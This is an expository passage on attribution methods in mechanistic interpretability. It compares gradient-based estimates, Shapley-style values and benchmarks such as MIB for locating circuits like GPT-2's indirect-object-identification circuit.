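When all three probabilities are 1, the slopes are the leave-one-out scores, (1, 0, 0). When all three are 1/2, the slopes are the Banzhaf values, (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). When all three equal t, the slopes are the weighted Banzhaf values for w = t, and averaging these over t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

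The same identities hold for any game. TN-SHAP-G uses the last one to compute Shapley values because its tensor network is a multilinear extension that is quick to evaluate. But for the original network, f is an average over 2ⁿ coalitions, and nothing in the network computes it. A backward pass gives slopes with respect to the components' real outputs rather than slopes of f.

### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

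*Attribution patching* uses those slopes to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output x with a stand-in x′:

estimated change = (slope of the score at x) · (x′ − x).

Approximating the components' effects takes one run to obtain the stand-ins, plus one forward and one backward pass on the original prompt, however many components there are. Measuring the effects exactly takes one run per component.

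*Integrated gradients* averages the slope over a series of blends between the stand-ins and the original outputs, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The results add up to the total change in the score if all the components change together. With enough blends, changing only one component at a time gives that component's own ablation effect.

*Neuron conductance* blends the network's input instead. At each step, it multiplies the slope of the score with respect to a neuron by the change in that neuron's output, then adds up these products. Within each layer, the neurons' results add up to the total change in the score if the whole signal passes through that layer.

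These averages resemble the Shapley value's average over t, but they blend real activations instead of choosing coalitions at random. Suppose that in the toy circuit A outputs 1, B and C each copy A's output, and the last layer adds the two copies and caps the sum at 1. If we scale the heads' outputs by a, b and c, the score is min(1, ab + ac). This agrees with the toy circuit's v when every factor is 0 or 1, but not in between.

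| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all heads together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Neuron conductance | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Attribution patching gives A a score of zero, although ablating A destroys the answer. The two copies add up to 2, far above the cap, so a small change in any head has no effect. This mismatch can't occur in the multilinear extension, because the slope for a component doesn't depend on how far that component is on, so the gradient at full activation equals the leave-one-out score exactly.

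A network whose score was exactly ab + ac − abc would have the same v, and integrated gradients over all its heads would give the Shapley values. So two networks that respond identically to every combination of ablations can have different integrated gradients. The Shapley axioms constrain only the on-off combinations, so they don't justify a method that depends on the states in between.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the estimate to connections. The score of a connection from part i to part j is

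(output of i on the original prompt − output of i on the other prompt) · (slope of the score with respect to the input of j).

EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network, while patching each connection exactly would take 9,793 runs for the graph of GPT-2 small's heads. *EAP-IG* uses the same difference in outputs as EAP but averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts, usually made by blending their input vectors. In the capped circuit, EAP gives every connection 0. EAP-IG gives 1 to the connection into A and 1/2 to each of the others, which matches Shapley Flow. This match depends on B and C being simple copies, so it wouldn't hold in general.

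### Correcting for interactions in the backward pass

Redundancy can also cause a flat slope inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this *attention self-repair* in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head uses the softmax function to turn its attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. The tokens are redundant in the same way as B and C, and the slope for each score is close to zero. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

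Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax with a higher *temperature*, which evens out the weights. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, doubling the temperature raises the third token's weight from 0.3 to 3.9 percent, so the first two tokens now compete with one that carries a different value, and their slopes no longer vanish.
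- It treats the scaling factor in LayerNorm as fixed, which removes the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to rescaling.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

The halving corrects a double count. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. The slope there is 120, so the estimated effect of setting x to 0 is 360, twice the true effect. The Shapley value would also split the product equally between its two factors if both were necessary players. But Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is crude when a component contributes much more to one factor than to the other.

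On a benchmark that measures how well circuits reproduce a model's behavior, GIM averaged 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and plain EAP 0.93. On another of the benchmark's measures, which ignores the sign of the scores, GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well. GIM always assumes that redundant attention scores change together. Edin and colleagues note that this is right only if the ablation would change them together.

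### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, aim instead at the effect of patching one component at a time. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated change = g · d + ½ d · (H d),

where d is the change in the component's output, g is the slope, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. An extra backward pass yields H d without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, not from the curvature of the patched component itself, which earlier corrections had used. For large changes, they divide d into K steps and correct each one.

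The errors cover the five heads with the largest true effects and are percentages of the range of true effects. GT stands for "greater-than", a task about comparing numbers.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, GT | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
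| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |

In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the previous-token head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, or 12th with the correction. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, partly because it is designed to estimate joint effects, and such a method should give redundant parts more credit than ablating them one at a time would.

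Curvature can't explain all the remaining error. In theory, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, but on Pythia-410M's IOI task, integrated gradients with 35 steps still had an error of about 18 percent, no better than with ten.

To save computation, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only heads with a high *reliability score*, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, this achieved 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. But computing the score requires the second-order term, which is the correction, so flagging a head takes as much computation as correcting it in one step. The correction also takes an extra backward pass for each head, while patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. For a few hundred heads, exact patching seems to take less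 computation and be more accurate.

Even a perfect correction would yield only single patching effects, which for the toy circuit are (1, 0, 0). Gradients take little compute, so a researcher can use them to find heads worth studying, then run coalitions of those heads to compute any of the values below.

### The values side by side

In the table, E stands for efficiency, S for symmetry, N for the null player axiom and A for additivity, all applied to the original v unless noted. Run counts are for an exact result with n components, and "connected" means one run per connected coalition.

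| Value | Players | Axioms kept | Runs needed | Extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, add-one-in | components | S, N, A | n + 1 | none |
| Shapley | components | E, S, N, A | 2ⁿ | none |
| Banzhaf | components | S, N, A | 2ⁿ | none |
| Weighted Banzhaf | components | S, N, A | 2ⁿ | chance w that others are on |
| Aggregated Positive Interactions | components | S, N | 2ⁿ | none |
| Core | components | E, N | 2ⁿ | none |
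| Least core | components | E; also S for the nucleolus and the egalitarian version | 2ⁿ | none |
| MinShap | components | S, N | 2ⁿ | none |
| Myerson, position, Hamiache–Navarro | components (links for position) | A; E if the graph is connected | connected | undirected graph |
| Directed Myerson and position values | components or links | A | up to 2ⁿ | directed graph; a split per link for position |
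| Upstream-first and asymmetric Shapley | components | E, N, A | coalitions that permitted orders reach | order of computation |
| Priority value | components | E, N, A | up to 2ⁿ | priority ranking |
| Causal Shapley | input features | E, S, N, A, for a causal v | 2ⁿ | causal model |
| Shapley value of the patching game | components | E, S, N, A, for the patched v | 2ⁿ | outputs saved from a healthy run |
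| Owen | components | E, N, A; S within groups | coalitions with at most one incomplete group | groups |
| Winter | components | E, N, A; S within the smallest groups | fewer than Owen for the same outer groups | nested groups |
| Shapley Flow | connections | E on every cut, N, A | every path in every depth-first order | directed graph, background prompt |
| Recursive Shapley | connections | E on every cut; S, N, A at each part | up to the order of 2^(n²) | directed graph, background prompt |
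| Attention flow | tokens in one layer | E, S, N, A, for a game of flows | 1 | attention weights |
| Shapley interaction index | groups of components | S, N, A | 2ⁿ | none |
| Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | groups of up to k | E, S, N, A | 2ⁿ | largest group size k |
| Myerson–Taylor | groups of up to k | A; E if the graph is connected | connected | undirected graph, k |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic scores | components or pairs | S, N | 2ⁿ | none |
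| Attribution patching, EAP | components or connections | A | 2 forward, 1 backward | gradients, second prompt or stand-ins |
| Integrated gradients, all together | components | E, A | 1 forward and 1 backward per blend | gradients, stand-ins |
| Neuron conductance | neurons | E across a layer, A | 1 forward and 1 backward per blend | gradients, baseline input |
| EAP-IG | connections | A | 1 forward and 1 backward per blend, plus saved outputs | gradients, second prompt |

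## How the methods disagree on known circuits

A full set of coalition scores is enough to compute most of the values in the table above. Aghilar and colleagues measured such a set for ten heads of the IOI circuit. They don't report Shapley or Banzhaf values for these heads, but their results limit what those values can be.

### Ten heads, 1,024 coalitions

The ten heads were chosen to cover five classes: name-mover, S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Each ablated head's output was replaced with its average over 30 sentences with three different names. The score was the logit difference averaged over 30 IOI prompts. Running the game on five samples of prompts took about 21 minutes in total on a single CPU.

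The table shows, in logits, each head's smallest and largest marginal contribution to any coalition and its add-one-in score. These three columns determine the unique, redundant and synergistic scores that Aghilar and colleagues report. The last column comes from a larger game with 26 players.

| Head | Class | Smallest | Add-one-in | Largest | Range with 26 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.083 to 1.289 |
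| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.182 to 1.839 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.016 to 2.585 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.095 to 2.643 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.037 to 3.373 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.122 to 1.725 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | −0.056 to 1.051 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | −0.573 to 2.035 |
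| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | −1.061 to 0.346 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | −0.721 to 0.977 |

A head's Shapley, Banzhaf and weighted Banzhaf values are averages of its marginal contributions, so they must lie between the smallest and largest of those contributions. The same is true of its Owen, Winter and upstream-first values, which average over fewer orders. If the core isn't empty, a head's share in it must also lie in this range, because the share can't be below the add-one-in score or above the leave-one-out score. This argument doesn't cover rules that change v, such as the Myerson value, or rules that credit connections.

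The four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0 raise the score in every coalition they join, so all of these rules give them positive values. The ranges of the other four heads include zero, so the sign of their values may depend on the rule. For example, the range for head 9.6 is −1.214 to 0.191.

The ranges determine less about the ranking. Head 9.6 never adds more than 0.191, while heads 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 5.5 never add less than 0.222, so 9.6 ranks below these four under every rule that averages contributions. In each of the other 41 pairs of heads, the two ranges overlap. The coalition scores themselves might still determine the order of some of those pairs, because a rule applies the same weights to both heads.

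MinShap, which scores a head by its smallest marginal contribution, would rank the three name movers lowest, although these heads normally write the answer. Their low contributions are less surprising because the ten players did not include the backup and negative name movers. Those heads could therefore compensate for a missing name mover, as in Wang, Variengien and colleagues' ablations, or counteract an active one.

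### Adding the backups as players

Aghilar and colleagues also ran a game with 26 heads, including several backups and both negative name movers. Name mover 9.9's largest contribution rose from 0.534 to 2.035, because the game now includes coalitions in which heads that could replace it are off.

Add-one-in scores changed too, falling from 0.467 to 0.017 for S-inhibition head 8.6 and from 0.153 to −0.299 for head 9.6. These scores would have been about the same if all 144 heads outside the coalition had been off in both games. The heads that weren't players must therefore have stayed on, so a head joining alone in the larger game has 16 fewer other heads active.

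The negative name movers, 11.10 and 10.7, have the two highest add-one-in scores in the larger game (1.169 and 1.052), so a ranking by this score would list the circuit's two best-known suppressors as its most helpful heads. In other coalitions, the same heads lower the logit difference by up to 1.532 and 2.016, respectively. Copy suppression may explain this, because these heads may suppress the incorrect name when the rest of the circuit is off.

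Only seven of the 26 heads had no negative contribution: the same six as before and induction head 6.9. Even this may be too many, because the figures probably come from a sample of the 67 million coalitions. Every coalition in the ten-player game is also a coalition in the larger game, with the other 16 heads on, so a head's range should be at least as wide in the larger game. Yet the smallest contribution of head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061, a large change compared with the variation between samples of prompts, which was at most 0.03 for this figure. The true ranges are therefore probably wider than the table shows.

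The 26 players also differ slightly from the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published. Heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replace backup heads 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

### Two doubtful readings

Aghilar and colleagues say the negative contributions of head 9.6 are consistent with its "known role" as a backup head. But Wang and colleagues classify it as a name mover, as do Aghilar and colleagues in their own table. Aghilar and colleagues also say that removing 9.6 improves the score when the main name movers are intact. This may be true, but a minimum over 512 coalitions doesn't show which coalition produced it.

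Aghilar and colleagues mainly find that activation patching misses heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which have low or negative add-one-in scores but contribute a lot in other coalitions. This finding depends on their definition of patching, which is restoring one head while the other nine are off. A name mover restored this way has no S-inhibition signal to read, so a low score is expected. The more usual experiment changes one head and leaves the others intact. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by patching heads one at a time, and 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect when Zhang and Wang patched GPT-2's components exactly. Aghilar and colleagues also report a perfect rank correlation between patching and their add-one-in scores, but acknowledge the two are the same number by construction.

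### Pairs of classes

The results for pairs are easier to compare with the circuit's wiring. The table gives the average synergy (the largest positive second difference) and redundancy (the largest negative one) for pairs of heads from two classes. The second column shows whether, in the published circuit, one class follows the other on a route to the answer or the two are substitutes, because they do the same job or lie on alternative routes.

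| Classes | Relation | Synergy, 10 players | Redundancy, 10 players | Synergy, 26 players | Redundancy, 26 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover, name mover | substitutes | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| S-inhibition, S-inhibition | substitutes | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Duplicate-token, induction | substitutes | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | substitutes | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
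| Name mover, S-inhibition | same route | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Name mover, induction | same route | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Name mover, duplicate-token | same route | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Name mover, previous-token | same route | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| S-inhibition, induction | same route | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| S-inhibition, duplicate-token | same route | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
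| S-inhibition, previous-token | same route | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Induction, previous-token | same route | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |

In the toy circuit, heads on the same route were synergistic and substitutes were redundant. If the same holds for IOI, redundancy should be larger in the first four rows and synergy in the other eight. With 26 players, all 12 rows fit this pattern. With ten players, only seven do, and four of the five exceptions involve name movers, whose backups were always on in that game. The pair scores therefore agree with the published wiring when the backups are players too. Some of the margins are small, though, and the 26-player figures again probably come from a sample.

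Aghilar and colleagues' summary of the ten-player game is less reliable. They state that pairs within the name-mover and S-inhibition classes are mostly redundant, but their table shows more synergy than redundancy in both classes. They also name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. That can't be the largest difference, because the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.380.

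### Recovering the published heads

Many comparisons on IOI test something simpler than shares or interactions, namely whether a method ranks the 26 published heads above the model's other 118. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, tested a *spectral* method that ranks heads without ablation and without a second prompt to supply stand-ins:

1. Take 100 IOI sentences and write five paraphrases of each.
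2. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and average the gradients for each sentence.
3. Within each layer's attention heads, find the few directions in weight space that account for 95 percent of the squared size of these averaged gradients.
4. Score each head by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times how well the layer's gradients agree from one sentence to another.

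They compared this ranking with those from EAP, EAP-IG and a variant of EAP-IG, using *mean average precision*. At each position where a published head appears, this measure takes the proportion of heads ranked up to that point that are published, then averages these proportions. A random ranking would score about 0.2. The spectral method scored 0.694, and the EAP methods scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

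The spectral method did at least as well as EAP-IG at the top of the ranking. Both methods' top ten heads were all in the published circuit. The spectral method gave the three name movers an average rank of 2.3, close to the best possible average of 2, whereas EAP-IG gave them 6.3. Between ranks 15 and 50, the spectral method fell behind EAP, which found more of the induction and duplicate-token heads. One factor in the spectral score is highest in layers 6 to 8 and the other in layers 9 to 11, so heads in earlier layers are at a disadvantage.

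Missing those heads seems to matter little for the behavior. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked heads' outputs with outputs from a corrupted prompt and measured how quickly the behavior disappeared. On IOI, the spectral ranking did about as well as the EAP rankings. Two methods can therefore disagree about which heads belong to the circuit and still be about equally good at finding heads whose replacement destroys the behavior.

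They then looked for heads that matter for IOI but not for 11 other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and naming a country from its capital. The method identified seven heads, six of them from the published circuit. The seventh, head 8.3, is in the same layer as two S-inhibition heads. The seven did not include name mover 10.0 or S-inhibition head 8.10.

### Credit without ablation

Chen, Plaat and van Stein's method, Unpack, also avoids ablation, but it recovers connections instead of a ranked list of heads. It also distinguishes which channel of a head a signal enters, such as its queries or keys. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the attention heads feeding the name movers' queries but only tenth among those feeding their keys, which matches the published circuit.

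These ranks exclude layer 0. When Chen and colleagues included it, the S-inhibition heads dropped from first to third among the inputs to the name movers' queries, and previous-token heads dropped from third to seventh among the inputs to the induction heads' keys.

To test whether the credit depended on the task, Chen and colleagues ran the method on matching sentences in which no name is repeated. The published feeders in layers 2 to 6 then appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the strongest other feeders appeared at most 19 points less often. Layer-0 components hardly changed. The researchers suggest that these components act like a constant offset that the network needs on every prompt.

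The methods disagree sharply about head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues classify as a duplicate-token head. Unpack ranks it among the largest contributors, with 11 to 13 percent of the credit entering the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It still gets 10 to 17 percent on sentences without a repeated name. In their 26-player game, Aghilar and colleagues found almost no coalition that the head helps. Turning it on never raised the logit difference by more than 0.066, and lowered it by 1.304 in the worst coalition. Unpack measures how much of the later heads' input comes from 0.1, not how much worse the model would do without it.

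Components that receive more credit often have larger causal effects. In five Pythia models, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component feeds later attention heads or MLPs, then cut off that communication. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between a component's score and the resulting damage ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the model and which parts they cut off.

They also tested Unpack on GPT-2 small's *greater-than* circuit, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien published in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 41. They checked four published claims about which components feed which later parts, and the source components in all four are above layer 0. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked component named in each claim had a median rank between 2 and 4.

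Judging a claim by its highest-ranked component is lenient. Of the six heads that one claim says feed MLP 8, head 5.5 ranked second among 60 candidates, but head 8.8 ranked 31st. The best of six candidates picked at random would rank first or second about one time in five. The overall comparison is more convincing, since components of the published circuit had a median rank of 8 and all others a median rank of 14, again without layer 0. Chen and colleagues had no matching control sentences for this task, so they couldn't separate credit that depends on the task from credit that components get on every prompt.

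### Published circuits as an answer key

All of these tests treat a published circuit as the correct answer. Agreement with the IOI circuit is weaker evidence than it appears because Wang and colleagues found that circuit by patching. EAP estimates the results of patching, so its high score partly measures how well it approximates the kind of experiment that produced the circuit. The spectral method and Unpack find many of the same heads in a different way, so their agreement, though less complete, is better evidence for the circuit.

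A list of heads also needs a cutoff, such as Wang and colleagues' 2 percent threshold for backup heads. In the 26-player game, published backup head 9.0 never added more than 0.034 logits, while head 5.6, which is not in the published circuit, added up to 0.381. Average precision still counts 9.0 as correct and 5.6 as a mistake, and it counts a published backup head as much as a name mover.

The list may also depend on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which different corrupted prompts led to different circuits for the same task, and in which circuits found with one sentence template didn't always carry over to paraphrases.

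### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, mostly avoid published circuits and test whether a method's circuit reproduces the model's behavior. A method ranks all the connections in a model. They keep the top 0.1 percent, ablate the rest and calculate

f = [v(circuit) − v(∅)] / [v(all) − v(∅)],

then repeat this for nine larger sizes, up to the whole model. A method's *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between f and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. A second measure averages f itself and rewards circuits that outperform the full model. A suppressor such as 10.7 therefore belongs in a good circuit by the first measure but not by the second.

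The fraction f becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Zhang and colleagues used a similar fraction. On the greater-than tasks in Pythia-160M, its values were far outside the range from 0 to 1 for every method, including a random ranking, because the intact and corrupted scores were too close together.

Mueller and colleagues also used a *planted circuit*. They trained a model to perform IOI through connections chosen in advance, an idea from the earlier benchmark InterpBench. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can calculate AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one outside it. Higher is better, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

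The table compares the two tests on IOI. "Second prompt" means the stand-ins are outputs from a sentence with a different name in place of the repeated one. Information flow routes links two parts if the output of one is similar to the input of the other. It is the only method listed that doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention. Learned mask trains a set of switches to turn off as many connections as possible while preserving the behavior.

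| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection, second prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
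| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The choice of stand-in changes EAP's distance on GPT-2 from 0.03 to about 0.30, as much as many changes of method do. Mueller and colleagues expected the second prompt to score best because their test always uses it as the stand-in. A good score therefore partly shows that the method and the test used the same stand-in. The choice makes little difference in Qwen. On the planted circuit, the order reverses, but the gap of 0.05 may be noise, since the random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5.

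The second prompt also affects what the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. That is not quite the same as completing the sentence. They supply eight variants of every IOI sentence, only some of which change the correct answer, so choosing a different variant could lead to a different circuit.

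Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did poorly on the other two models. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer examples because patching thousands of connections is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Redundancy alone can't explain the AUROC of 0.28 on the planted circuit, because it would give backup connections a score of zero, the same as idle connections, and the AUROC would be near 0.5. For the AUROC to fall so far below chance, most of the circuit's connections must have scored lower than idle ones.

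The two tests also rank the methods differently. Information flow routes did much worse than EAP-IG on GPT-2 but matched one version of it on the planted circuit. A method that reproduces the behavior well may therefore not be the best at finding the connections that produce it.

Attributing behavior to whole components works poorly throughout, partly because of the scoring rule. Keeping a head counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of heads quickly reaches the limit on connections. Shapley or Banzhaf values for heads would have the same disadvantage.

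### Neurons as players

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP, a newer gradient method, outperforms the other attribution methods on MIB. RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals in its MLPs. It then multiplies the resulting gradient by the change in a component's output, as attribution patching does.

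Arora and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of subject-verb agreement, and tested each circuit in two ways. *Faithfulness* compares the full model's score to the circuit's score when everything else is ablated. *Completeness* compares the model's score without the circuit to its score with everything ablated. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP were enough for nearly perfect results on both.

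The size of a circuit depended heavily on the choice of players. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the same MLPs' output vectors. Arora and colleagues think neurons work better because each neuron, unlike each output coordinate, passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes the network more likely to use neurons separately.

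A circuit can pass both tests perfectly and still leave out a backup, as {A, B} does in the toy circuit. A and B alone score 1, the same as the full circuit. Removing them leaves only C, which scores 0, the same as with everything off. The tests use only these four of the eight coalitions, and C's role shows up in another, {A, C}.

### What a planted circuit can settle

A planted circuit can expose an omission like this one because the researchers know that C is there. Mueller and colleagues included one because they consider a full test of completeness impractical when the true circuit is unknown. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, so about one time in five it ranked a connection outside the circuit above one inside it. But the test covers only one small model, and a network trained to follow a plan may develop fewer backups and suppressors than an ordinary language model.

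Planting a circuit also doesn't establish how much credit each part should get. If researchers planted the toy circuit in a network, they would know all its connections and all eight coalition scores. The Shapley value would still give A, B and C scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while the Owen value with B and C in one group would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and Shapley Flow would give 1, 1/2 and 1/2. No further experiment on the network could show which of these is correct.
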